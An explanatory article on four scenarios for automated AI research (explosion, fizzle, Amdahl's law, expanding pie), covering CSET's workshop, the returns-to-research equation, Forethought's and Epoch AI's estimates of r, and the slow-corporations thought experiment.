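# Four scenarios for automated AI research: explosion, fizzle, Amdahl's law and the expanding pie

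## The four scenarios and the terms they share

AI research is the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable or cheaper to run, and the leading companies now hand part of it to their own AI systems. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute describes how AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step jobs on a computer, write code, repair research infrastructure and run experiments. On some projects they also propose and test ideas, while people set the priorities and judge which results deserve more work. The RAND Corporation paper *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI now produces most of the new code at several leading companies, but no system that a company has disclosed sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

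Automation of AI research means any use of AI that speeds up this work, from help with coding to doing all of it. Under full automation, AI systems run the whole research process without any human contribution. The subject attracts more attention than the automation of, say, accounting because it could create a feedback loop in which better AI does more research, which in turn produces better AI.

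The idea goes back to the British statistician Good (1966), who reasoned that a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could build still better ones and set off an "intelligence explosion". He thought this machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

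In current debate, an "intelligence explosion" means an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. The related term "recursive self-improvement" is more ambiguous. The Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) explains that some companies apply it to any AI contribution to better models, while others reserve it for a fully autonomous process. Under the loose definition, it began years ago, when researchers first used one generation of models to write code for the next, but nobody has yet shown it under the strict definition. Much of the public argument over whether it has "started" is therefore about which definition to use.

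### The workshop

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, held a private meeting for people with competing expectations about how far automation could go and what would follow. The participants came from frontier AI companies, government, academia and civil society, and talked for a day and a half. Toner, Beers and colleagues published the results in January 2026 as *When AI Builds AI*. The fourteen authors include Steve Newman of the Golden Gate Institute for AI, Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, and researchers from Redwood Research, the AI Futures Project and Microsoft.

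Helen Toner, who leads CSET, described the meeting in a February 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, *Approaching the AI Event Horizon?* She said four participants were arguing so intensely before the first coffee break that they stayed in their seats and continued through it. Two of them were known for opposing positions. Thomas Larsen co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated research leads quickly to superhuman AI, and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, which treats AI as a technology that will spread at an ordinary pace. The others were Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic. Carlini kept pressing the others to name the first development on which their predictions differed. They expected much the same things for 2026 and 2027, so the next year's data is unlikely to settle the disagreement.

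Participants with strong views mostly fell into two camps. One expected rapid progress towards a high degree of automation and very advanced systems, and the other expected slower progress that would level off much sooner. Toner and colleagues found that the two camps kept talking past each other because they had different mental models of how automation proceeds. For example, both might accept that AI now writes much of a company's code. Someone who expects AI's share of the work to climb steadily to 100% will see this as an early stage of that climb. Someone who thinks of how assembly code replaced punch cards, and higher-level languages replaced assembly code, will see it as another in a long series of changes that have not eliminated the need for programmers. They can argue about the observation at length without discussing the assumption on which they differ.

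Toner identified two core disagreements. The first is whether AI will replace everything that humans do in research. The second is how soon bottlenecks will appear if it does. A bottleneck is an input or task that limits the speed of the whole process, however fast the rest becomes.

### Four pictures of where automation leads

Toner and colleagues describe four pictures.

In the explosion scenario, AI does a growing share of AI research. At first it makes research perhaps 20% more productive than it would be with humans alone, but each improvement helps produce the next, so productivity grows to 10 times the human-only level, then 100, then 1,000. Tasks that AI can't do at first are soon automated too, human involvement and understanding fall towards zero, and AI systems become far more capable than people.

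The fizzle begins the same way, with AI doing more and more of the research. But the research yields too little, relative to its inputs, to drive a further round of gains. Capabilities level off fairly early, even as automation continues to rise.

The Amdahl's law scenario is named after a rule in computer science that speeding up one part of a system helps less and less, because the other parts come to limit its performance. In this scenario, AI automates some activities, such as writing code and running experiments, but cannot do others, such as devising new research programmes or operating data centres. Overall progress continues at a manageable pace that depends on the remaining human work, and people stay closely involved.

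In the expanding pie, AI also takes over some activities, but researchers repeatedly discover that further progress calls for new kinds of contribution that AI cannot yet make. Progress may be very rapid, and humans remain central to it. (Toner and colleagues adapted their drawings of this picture and the previous one from Kapoor's.)

| Scenario | Does full automation arrive? | Pace of AI progress | What humans still do |
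|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion | Yes | Keeps accelerating | In the end, almost nothing |
| Fizzle | Possibly; AI's share keeps rising | Slows, and capabilities level off early | A shrinking share of the work |
| Amdahl's law | No | Manageable | The tasks AI cannot do |
| Expanding pie | No, as long as new kinds of work keep appearing | Possibly very rapid | New kinds of work that AI cannot yet do |

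Explosion and fizzle are two variants of one "productivity-multiplier" model. They differ in how much progress a given amount of research effort produces, which mathematical models of the loop express as a single number. A person can therefore believe that AI will one day do all AI research and still expect no explosion.

The expanding pie also separates two claims that people tend to hold together, that humans stay central and that progress is slow. The Amdahl's law picture contains both, which may be why sceptics of an explosion often infer one from the other. Suppose AI ran all of a company's experiments and a few hundred people chose which ones to run. If each choice directed fifty times as much work as before, the company might move very fast with people still at the centre of everything it did. Toner pointed out on The Cognitive Revolution that the loop cannot run away if a human has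 to think through every result. But progress could still be much faster than it was in 2025.

Toner and colleagues offer the four scenarios as dynamics that might operate together to different degrees, rather than as rival forecasts. Coding might follow one scenario while the choice of research direction follows another, and the balance might shift over time. The explosion, as they define it, also includes bottlenecks, but AI soon overcomes them. During one of those bottlenecks, progress would look roughly as the Amdahl's law scenario predicts, and an observer could distinguish the two only by how long the bottleneck lasted.

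The four scenarios don't cover every possibility. Toner finds it useful to think of AI progress as an S-shaped curve and to ask how long the slow lead-up lasts, how steep the middle is and how high the ceiling is. She observed that most people combine the answers in one of two ways (short, steep and high, or long, gradual and low), though other combinations are possible. Her own default expectation is roughly that progress will plateau above human level. Progress would then level off, as in the fizzle, but the consequences might be closer to those of the explosion.

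All four scenarios describe the pace of AI research, not its effects on other fields. Some workshop participants thought it obvious that AI that could automate AI research would also succeed at most other things. Others expected it to need costly new data and slow trial and error in each new field, from drug discovery to running a company. If the second group is right, research inside AI companies could become highly automated some time before the rest of the world saw much effect.

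### What AI research consists of

The claim that AI will automate AI research can be modest or enormous, depending on how much work the speaker includes. Toner and colleagues start from the two main technical jobs at a frontier company. Research scientists propose hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results, choose among competing ideas and decide which projects get computing time. Research engineers write the code for experiments, watch for crashes during the run, track down bugs, make the software more efficient, build simulated environments for training and gather or generate data. The jobs overlap in practice. There is also a good deal of work around them, such as raising money, hiring and managing hardware. Toner and colleagues also count the design and manufacture of better chips as AI research where it improves AI.

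The two kinds of work take very different amounts of time. Owen (2024), in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, asked eight researchers how they spent their days. Six stressed the importance of planning and forming hypotheses, but their descriptions suggested that this work was quick. All eight described engineering and debugging as time-consuming, and it remained a core part of the job even for senior people. Eight interviews from 2024 are weak evidence about what AI can do now, but the division of time they describe matters for all four scenarios, because AI could take over most of the hours in a project without taking over a small, quick part that the project can't proceed without.

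Many researchers expect that small part to be the difficult one. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 people from frontier companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Fifteen distinguished coming up with research ideas from executing them, and often expected the first to be harder to automate. The missing ability is often called "research taste", a feel for which experiments are worth running. Two interviewees said that AI can produce thousands of ideas, and that the hard part is telling the good ones from the bad. A doctoral student added that most research ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously, and that even experts with decades of experience struggle to pick those few. The student also said that machine-learning models tend to learn what is typical in their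 data.

A professor in the same study saw no such obstacle. He viewed much of AI research as one gigantic search through the choices that affect a model's performance, which a machine with enough computing power could carry out and keep improving. Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automation, while academics more often saw major obstacles. The company researchers have seen earlier objections fail firsthand, but they also work for firms that have investors to impress. The sample is weak evidence for either view, because Field and colleagues did not select people at random and most of the 182 they invited did not take part.

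### Compute, software progress and uplift

Compute is the hardware and processing time that companies use to train AI systems, run them and test research ideas. These uses compete, so a company that runs another hundred thousand automated researchers has less compute left for their experiments. Compute came up as a possible limit in 11 of the 25 interviews by Field and colleagues, though some interviewees regarded it as an engineering problem that further scaling would solve.

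Software progress means getting more from a fixed amount of compute through better algorithms, data and methods. If a new training method reaches the same test score with half the compute, software quality has doubled by that measure. AI systems can also improve without software progress, when a company buys more chips and trains a bigger model with the same methods. If models start improving faster, it matters whether software or added compute is responsible, because a feedback loop that runs on software alone does not have to wait for new factories and power stations.

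Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds something up, so an uplift figure means little unless the reader knows what was sped up. It can be a single task. Toner and colleagues quote a passage in which Anthropic's security engineers resolve certain problems three times as quickly as when they scanned the code by hand for 10 to 15 minutes. It can also be one person's work. One of Owen's interviewees thought a 20–50% gain in their own productivity was an extremely optimistic upper bound for the following five years. Or it can be a whole research programme. According to *Iron Makes Iron*, a post by an OpenAI employee in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, judged that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's best guess that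 AI accounted for about 80% of that speed-up.

A large uplift on one task may give the whole programme only a small one. If a project spends half its time on coding and half on waiting for experiments to finish, an AI that writes the code instantly makes the project only twice as fast, and the experiments become the bottleneck. Uplift for a programme also differs from self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI's own contribution keeps speeding up progress without growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs. A laboratory that works at double speed year after year has an uplift of two but is not accelerating. The uplift has to keep growing to produce an explosion of the kind Toner and colleagues describe.

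## The explosion scenario and the feedback loop behind it

Proponents of the explosion scenario think automated research could supply that growing uplift. The fullest statement of their argument is Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson. Eth and Davidson ask whether progress would slow down if the supply of AI hardware stopped growing on the day AI became able to do all AI research. They think it at least decently likely that progress would instead accelerate for some time, though they say nobody can be confident either way.

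*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) argues that preliminary evidence makes an explosion possible. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They see a coherent path to an explosion that fits the existing evidence. They think automation has not yet raised productivity enough to start one, though newer systems are probably getting close. They also list four things that could prevent it: diminishing returns, shortages of compute and data, tasks that resist automation, and steps that take time. Given the stakes, they want governments to make companies report how far they have automated their research.

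The two papers aren't independent, since Eth and Davidson are among the 22. Pachocki and Clark know more than outsiders about what automation has achieved, but their employers benefit if people believe it will achieve a great deal.

### From better AI to more researchers and back

In the feedback loop as Chan and colleagues describe it, each better generation of AI enlarges the research workforce that builds the next.

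Suppose a company has AI that can do everything its research staff can do, and runs a large number of copies. One group of copies finds a way to run the same model with half the computing power, so the company can run twice as many copies on the same chips. Another group finds a more efficient way to train models, and the company uses the computing power this saves to train a more capable one. The next generation of automated researchers is more numerous and more capable than the last, and it works on developing the generation after that, and so on.

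Other technologies have contributed to their own improvement without setting off runaway progress. Engineers, for example, have used computers to design better chips for decades. Chan and colleagues think AI research may differ because AI could replace people across a growing share of the work. Under full automation, each software advance would speed up all of the work.

They also give reasons why this might happen in AI research before most other fields. The work is mainly digital and has many clear measures of success. AI companies have a strong competitive motive to automate it and unmatched data on how their own employees do it.

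The argument concentrates on software because a company can use a better model for research almost immediately, while better chips and data centres can take years to build. Forethought calls an explosion driven by better software alone a "software intelligence explosion". Holding hardware constant makes the case harder to prove, because it leaves out the chips that companies would almost certainly keep buying. But if the argument works without more chips, regulators who track AI progress by counting chips could miss most of that progress.

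### How large the automated workforce could be

Chan and colleagues estimate that a single leading developer could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million top human researchers. Frontier companies currently employ thousands.

AI models produce text in small pieces called tokens, and OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion of them per day. In a test of AI research skills, models produced an average of about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly one working day for a person. Dividing 10 trillion by 500,000 gives 20 million researcher-days of work per day. Chan and colleagues allow for this estimate being too high or too low by about a factor of ten.

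This estimate assumes that AI systems have reached expert level and that they cost about as much to run as today's systems. The second assumption is doubtful, because the 500,000 tokens are what the models in the test produced in the time available, and an AI that matched an expert might need far more. The estimate also assumes that the company uses all of its capacity for running models on research, leaving none for its customers.

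In a much less favourable case that Forethought considers, the first AI able to do all AI research might have to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people, about what a frontier company already has. Eth and Davidson expect the computation required to fall soon afterwards. They estimated in 2025 that software efficiency was doubling about every six months, and at that pace a thousandfold reduction would take five years. Chan and colleagues cite faster falls in the price of running a model at a fixed level of ability, from 9-fold to 900-fold a year depending on the task, partly because of cheaper hardware. At those rates, a thousandfold reduction would take between one and three years.

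### When the loop speeds up

A huge workforce would not guarantee an explosion, because research gets harder as people use up the easy ideas. Forethought uses a toy model to illustrate how the larger workforce and the rising difficulty work against each other.

At the start, one AI researcher writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough new ideas to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two AI researchers. The second doubling requires more papers, but there are now twice as many researchers to write them. Whether it takes less time than the first depends on how many more papers it requires.

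| | Fizzle | Steady progress | Explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers needed for the first three doublings | 2, 6, 18 | 2, 4, 8 | 2, 3, 4.5 |
| AI researchers at work | 1, 2, 4 | 1, 2, 4 | 1, 2, 4 |
| Months each doubling takes | 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 2, 2 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 |

Ideas get harder to find in all three columns. Progress still accelerates in the last column because the work required for each doubling grows by less than a factor of two while the workforce doubles.

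Chan and colleagues express the same contest in an equation that economists often use for innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is software quality, or how much AI capability a fixed stock of compute yields, and dA/dt is the speed at which it improves. E is effective research labour, the combined work of humans and AI measured in human-researcher equivalents. The exponent λ (lambda) sets how much extra labour speeds up progress. Doubling the labour doubles the speed if λ is 1 and raises it by less if λ is below 1, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) sets how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves. A higher β means each further percentage gain takes more effort. For simplicity, the equation leaves out limits on compute and data.

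To see whether progress is accelerating, divide both sides by A. This gives the proportional growth rate of software quality:

growth rate = A^(−β) × E^λ

When humans do the research, E can grow only as fast as companies can hire. Under full automation, Chan and colleagues assume that E rises in proportion to A, so that E = kA, where k is a constant. Substituting kA for E gives:

growth rate = k^λ × A^(λ−β)

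Every improvement in software raises the growth rate if λ is larger than β, which makes the exponent on A positive, and lowers it if λ is smaller. Chan and colleagues define the returns to research effort, r, as λ/β, so growth accelerates when r > 1.

Forethought defines r as the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles once. Researchers can therefore try to estimate r from the period when humans did the research, but estimates so far range from well below 1 to well above it.

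The step from E to kA is easy to miss, but much of the argument depends on it. It is sound if software progress means running the same AI more cheaply, because half the cost allows twice as many copies. It is much less obviously sound if progress means more capable AI, because nobody knows how many extra researchers a given gain in ability is worth. Chan and colleagues call their assumption of proportionality "potentially questionable", and it could be wrong in either direction. They point out that even an enormous number of mediocre researchers might not be able to replace one genius, in which case gains in ability would count for more than they assume.

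### Ten times the pace in 17 months

Chan and colleagues work through an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which are averages of central estimates for three areas of AI research. These values make r about 1.39. The example assumes full automation and no other bottleneck, so it illustrates what the equation implies and is not a forecast.

The difference between λ and β is 0.39, so each time software quality doubles, the growth rate rises by a factor of 2^0.39, or about 1.31. Each doubling therefore takes about 76% as long as the last. The first takes 4.5 months, based on a recent estimate of how long software improvements alone take to double training efficiency. The second takes 3.4 months, the third takes 2.6, and the ninth takes about two weeks.

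For the pace to increase tenfold, software has to double about 8.5 times. Rounding up to nine doublings, the total time is:

4.5 months × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

At that point, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

The equation has a serious defect, which appears if the example runs a little longer. The doublings get shorter so quickly that an infinite number of them fit into about 19 months, so software quality would become infinite two months after the pace reaches ten times today's. In the explosion column of Forethought's toy model, it becomes infinite after eight months.

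Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this is impossible. Researchers have to solve some problems in sequence, and hardware can run only so fast, so r must eventually fall below 1. They also warn that economists have tested such equations on growth of a few percent a year, far below the rates in an explosion.

Because of this defect, the equation can't predict where an explosion would stop, but the defect doesn't rule one out. A run that ended after software became a thousand times better would still transform the field. Eth and Davidson see no good reason to expect the limit to lie just above the first AI that can do all AI research. They argue that humans are presumably just the first beings on Earth intelligent enough to do science, not the most intelligent possible. They also expect training the first such AI to take far more computation than a human brain uses in growing to adulthood,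 which would leave plenty of room for improvement.

The 17-month example is conservative in one respect, because it assumes that software progress starts at its current pace even after millions of automated researchers arrive. If their arrival immediately sped up research, progress would jump to a faster pace before the feedback loop completed its first cycle.

### The slow corporations

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Ryan Greenblatt, the main author, and Eli Lifland try to estimate the size of that jump by considering what would happen if research labour became much scarcer. Greenblatt took part in CSET's workshop, and Lifland co-wrote *AI 2027*.

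A thought experiment compares three imaginary companies with the same total amount of compute. NormalCorp is like a future frontier AI company, with 4,000 researchers and engineers and one year to work. SlowCorp has 800 people, none better than the median employee at a frontier company, and one week. AutomatedCorp has 200,000 people, all world-class, and 50 years. It represents a company whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as humans, and so do 50 years of thinking in one calendar year.

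SlowCorp would presumably get very little done. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's entire output in a tenth of a year or less, making it at least ten times as productive. Going from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp brings the same 50-fold increase in time and an even larger increase in staff, so he expects it to speed up progress at least tenfold, with a best guess of about 20-fold. Anyone who thinks SlowCorp would achieve little, but doubts that AutomatedCorp would do much better than NormalCorp, needs to explain why more and better labour stops helping at just the level today's companies have reached.

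Greenblatt also imagines aliens who think 50 times more slowly than humans and have only median researchers, but own just as many computers. If they ran the same thought experiment, they would be considering roughly the upgrade from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, which we already believe makes a large difference. Unless we have a specific reason to think our position differs from theirs, we should expect our own upgrade to make a large difference too.

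The two steps might be asymmetrical in several ways, and Greenblatt allows for one of them in the set-up. Each person added to a project helps less as the project grows, so he makes AutomatedCorp's workforce 50 times larger than NormalCorp's but SlowCorp's only five times smaller.

The main objection is that taking away labour could do great damage while adding it does little good, because a company will tend to divide its money between staff and chips so that an extra dollar helps about as much either way. Greenblatt compares this to growing wheat. A farmer with a hundredth of the water would lose most of the crop, but a hundred times the water on the same land would hardly help.

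He doubts that this matters much. In the 12 years or so after AlexNet, an image-recognition system that helped start the deep-learning boom, the compute available for AI research increased more than ten-million-fold. If labour and compute had to stay in a narrow balance, he argues, research would have stalled in that time. Companies have also never been free to choose the ideal mix of the two, because they can't pay people to think 50 times faster.

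This reply is reasonable but not decisive, because compute grew over many years and researchers had time to adapt their methods, whereas automation might multiply labour much more suddenly. Total compute may also be the wrong measure. Suppose researchers learn most from experiments almost as large as the biggest models. Those models have grown along with the supply of compute, so the number of such experiments a company can run may not have risen much. In that case, we can learn little from the last decade about what would happen if labour multiplied while the number of large experiments stayed the same. Greenblatt and Lifland offer intuitions rather than measurements, and Greenblatt says that without experiments that vary the amount of labour, it would be hard to become confident that extra labour adds little.

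### How fast and how far

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, Forethought, 2025) combines the initial jump, the feedback loop and a ceiling on software in one simulation. The simulation starts when a company deploys AI equivalent to replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies that think 30 times as fast. This increases research labour 900-fold, and compute stays constant from then on.

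They expect this 900-fold increase to make software progress only about eight times as fast at first, with a range from 2 to 32, because researchers working in parallel get in each other's way and must share the same compute for their experiments. In one of their calculations, having 30 times as many researchers speeds up progress by a factor of 2.8, and having them think 30 times as fast speeds it up by a further factor of 5.5, for a total of about 15. They chose the lower estimate of eight to be cautious.

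After the jump, the pace depends on r. They give it a starting value between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. To avoid infinite progress, they make r fall by a fixed amount each time software doubles, until it reaches zero at a ceiling between a million and ten million billion (10^16) times the efficiency of the first fully automated system. The simulation repeatedly draws random values from these ranges and counts how often each outcome occurs.

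| Amount of AI progress | Chance that it fits into one year | Chance that it fits into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | About 20% | About 10% |

A "year's worth" here means a year of overall AI progress at recent rates, from software and extra compute together. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of that progress to software, so three years' worth equals six years of software improvement. For comparison, three years separated GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent page, from the first version of ChatGPT. They think progress over a year could easily be more than 3 times as fast and might be more than 10 times as fast, but would not be 30 times as fast without a radically new approach to AI.

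Given full automation, the 40% figure comes closest to their probability of an intelligence explosion, if that means years of progress in months. This is more moderate than either side usually expects from the other. They call it a back-of-the-envelope calculation and ask readers not to put much faith in the specific numbers.

The ceiling is the least certain input. Davidson and Houlden estimate that the first fully automated system will need between a hundred and a million times as much computation to learn as a human does. They add another 4 to 10 powers of ten for possible improvements on the human brain, such as better learning material and faster communication between minds. They admit to a fair amount of guesswork here. The largest historical gain they cite is about a hundredfold over three years, which offers little support for gains on this scale.

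Davidson and Houlden's loop is also much weaker than the one in the 17-month example, even though both have r above 1. The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but how sharply it accelerates also depends on how much each doubling of labour adds to the pace. Chan and colleagues use an exponent of 1.40 for this, while Davidson and Houlden use a median of 0.3 because they allow for duplicated work and the need to share compute. With their median values, the second doubling takes about 97% as long as the first, compared with 76% in the example. The acceleration soon fades as r falls, so the initial eightfold jump provides nearly all the extra speed.

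The slow-corporations argument matters whether or not the feedback loop sustains itself, because a large enough initial jump in the pace of progress would produce a very fast year either way. Forethought's first report considers a case where r is only 0.7 and progress slows from the start. If the first doubling takes a month, software still becomes about 30 times better in a little under a year.

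*AI 2027* predicted something faster than this middle course. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) starts from a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. Its median forecast, with wide error margins, is that going from there to superintelligence would take about one year if training compute did not increase. Davidson and Houlden put the chance of an explosion faster than that at roughly 20%.

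*AI 2027* uses a method that doesn't depend on r. It estimates how long human researchers would need to reach the next milestone without AI's help, then divides by the factor by which AI speeds up research at that stage. If humans would need ten years and AI makes research 20 times as fast, the step takes six months. *AI 2027* repeats this for each milestone up to superintelligence. The method avoids infinite progress, but it requires guessing how much AI that doesn't exist yet would speed up research. According to Davidson and Houlden, *AI 2027* gives a factor of 5 for the superhuman coder and 417 for an AI that matches the best human researchers and is far faster and more numerous.

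In a December 2025 update to its model, AI Futures (2025) forecast the full automation of coding about three to five years later than it had before, largely because it now expected AI to speed up research less before that point.

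## The fizzle scenario and the estimates of diminishing returns

Many fields of research need more and more people just to keep improving at the same rate, a pattern economists call diminishing returns to research. Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020) measured this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, and their best-known case is the computer chip. The number of transistors that fit on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s. By the 2010s, each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had at the start.

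In the fizzle scenario, each improvement in AI is harder to find than the last, and the difficulty grows faster than the automated workforce. AI could therefore go from doing half of the research to doing nearly all of it while each year brings a smaller gain than the year before.

The chip figures on their own don't favour a fizzle over an explosion. Over about four decades, transistor density doubled roughly twenty times, while research effort grew 18-fold, or just over four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore went with about five doublings of density. The returns to research effort, r, are a ratio of this kind, and a fully automated loop speeds up whenever r is above 1. Chip research did not speed up in this way because it relied on human researchers, and denser chips did not bring a matching increase in chip designers. Chan and colleagues note that Bloom and colleagues measured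 effort by spending, which covers equipment as well as people, so r for labour alone would be lower than five. Still, ideas in a field can get much harder to find while r stays well above 1.

### A worked example with r below 1

In the previous section's equation, the growth rate of software quality is A^(−β) × E^λ. With λ = 0.7 and β = 1.0, r is 0.7. If full automation immediately multiplies a company's research labour by ten, the pace of progress rises by a factor of 10^0.7, or about five.

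From then on, labour grows in proportion to software quality, so the growth rate is proportional to:

A^(0.7 − 1.0) = A^(−0.3)

Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(−0.3), or about 0.81, and so takes about 1.23 times as long as the last. The pace returns to its old level after n doublings, where:

2^(0.3n) = 10^0.7, so n ≈ 7.75

By then, software is about 215 (2^7.75) times better than when full automation began. We can put dates on the example by assuming that software doubled every 4.5 months before full automation, the rate Chan and colleagues use in their own example.

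| Months since full automation | Total gain in software quality | Pace compared with before automation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 5.0 times |
| 2 | 4 times | 3.3 times |
| 6 | 16 times | 2.2 times |
| 11 | 64 times | 1.4 times |
| 17 | 215 times | The same |
| 48 | 4,096 times | 0.4 times |

A fizzle can therefore still produce a lot of progress. In the first 17 months, the company makes progress that would have taken almost three years at its old pace. A rival whose software kept doubling every 4.5 months would need nearly five years to catch up, and would probably have to keep hiring people and buying chips to sustain that pace.

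In the bottom row, research is fully automated but progress slows. After four years, the company has the equivalent of about 41,000 times its original research staff, yet its software improves less than half as fast as it did when people did the work.

The 17-month explosion in the previous section ended with a total gain of about 500-fold, not very different from the fizzle's 215-fold. But by the end, the company in the explosion was improving ten times as fast as at the start, while the company in the fizzle had slowed to its original rate.

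If r is below 1, progress keeps slowing but never stops. Software quality in the example has no upper limit, so it will always double again eventually. Toner and colleagues' version of the fizzle, in which capabilities level off, also requires a ceiling, a point beyond which no better algorithm exists or better algorithms no longer make the system more capable. A ceiling could also end an explosion that began with r well above 1. The claim that r is below 1 and the claim that there is a ceiling need separate evidence, because we can't infer from past returns to research how much is left to discover.

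### Estimates of r

Most of the current debate relies on estimates from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, published them in November 2025.

Their main method compares the growth of research effort with the growth of its results. For effort, they counted papers on computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models in OpenAlex, a database of scholarly publications. They counted papers rather than researchers partly because more productive researchers publish more. For results, they used existing estimates of how quickly the compute needed to reach a given performance had fallen. They then calculated which values of r fitted both series, starting from deliberately vague assumptions.

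The central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. The 90% interval for language models, 1.069 to 3.212, is entirely above the threshold of 1. The intervals for the other two subfields, 0.727 to 2.094 and 0.380 to 2.708, include 1, so the data for those subfields are consistent with either an explosion or a fizzle.

An interval of this kind leaves out any uncertainty about whether the model and the data are sound, and Ho and Whitfill doubt both. Counting papers on language models misses ideas from elsewhere. For example, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, uses "residual connections", which owe much to work in computer vision. They also had only an average rate of software improvement for each subfield, so they had to assume that the pace was constant. They suspect that the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem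 at length before answering, may have sped it up.

The fitted equation also has a λ above 1, which implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. This is hard to believe, since researchers get in each other's way. Ho and Whitfill call it unrealistic and hope that the ratio λ/β is more reliable than either number alone. The 17-month explosion example uses λ and β separately, so its timing is less well supported than its direction.

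They also tried a method that does without papers. If software improves at a steady rate, r equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. For OpenAI after late 2022, they estimated that spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold, while software efficiency in the field roughly tripled. As continuous growth rates, these are 1.3, 0.85 and 1.1. They gave compute about two-thirds of the weight, in line with its share of research spending. So:

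r ≈ 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

This value of r is slightly below the threshold, whereas the estimate based on the paper count for language models was clearly above it. The OpenAI figures leave out academic research, which OpenAI also draws on and which has probably grown more slowly. Including it would lower the estimated growth of inputs and raise the estimate of r. However, academic ideas may matter less than this adjustment implies if many of them fail at the scale of frontier models.

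The result is also very sensitive to the estimate of software progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects several estimates. Some cover only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data, and others cover the whole process of building a model. Dividing each estimate by Ho and Whitfill's figure for OpenAI's inputs gives the following values.

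| Yearly gain in software efficiency | What the estimate covers | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Pretraining, small models | 0.35 |
| 2.5-fold | Pretraining, frontier scale | 0.80 |
| 3-fold | Pretraining | 0.96 |
| 3.5-fold | Whole process | 1.09 |
| 10-fold | Whole process | 2.0 |

These values are rough, because the estimates of software progress cover different years and the inputs come from one company. But they imply anything from a rapid fizzle to a strong explosion, and the tenfold figure is Ho's own 2026 estimate. Until researchers agree on how fast software has been improving, they can't use this method to tell whether r is above or below 1.

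Nearly all these estimates also leave open whether experiments would run short of compute after automation. Under one simple assumption about this compute limit, Ho and Whitfill's values for r all fall by two-thirds, to below 1.

### Why the true value could be lower or higher

The most important reason to think the estimates are too high is that compute and software improved together. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* and, according to Cunningham and colleagues, estimated the yearly gain from better pretraining algorithms at 1.5-fold for small models and 2.5-fold at frontier scale. Over ten years, these rates compound to gains of about 60-fold and 9,500-fold.

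The transformer accounts for part of this difference. It saves a lot of compute in large training runs and relatively little in small ones, so its advantage over older designs has grown as companies built larger models. Some of what looks like ten years of steady software progress may therefore come from a few discoveries that became more useful as new chips allowed larger training runs. If the supply of chips stopped growing, that part of the progress would stop too, and r would be lower than the historical record suggests.

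The LessWrong forum post *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* similarly concludes that the largest past advances needed large amounts of compute. One commenter objected that researchers first found the three largest advances the post discusses, including the transformer, in tiny experiments. Each experiment took about an hour on one high-end AI chip, roughly a ten-millionth of the compute used in a current frontier training run. In the commenter's view, what matters is whether small experiments can reveal improvements that work at large scale, even if those improvements do little at small scale.

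The objection makes it more plausible that automated researchers could keep finding good ideas without more chips, but it doesn't remove the bias in r. A company with a fixed stock of compute would benefit from each new idea at its present scale, but growth in its models would no longer make its old ideas more valuable each year.

The true value of r may also be higher than the estimates, because most of them leave out post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant or agent, and scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and carry out long tasks. Both have made AI systems more capable. If the same researchers produced these gains as well as the measured ones, each unit of effort achieved more than the estimates show. The highest values of r in the table above come from estimates that cover the whole process, which suggests how much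 these omissions could matter.

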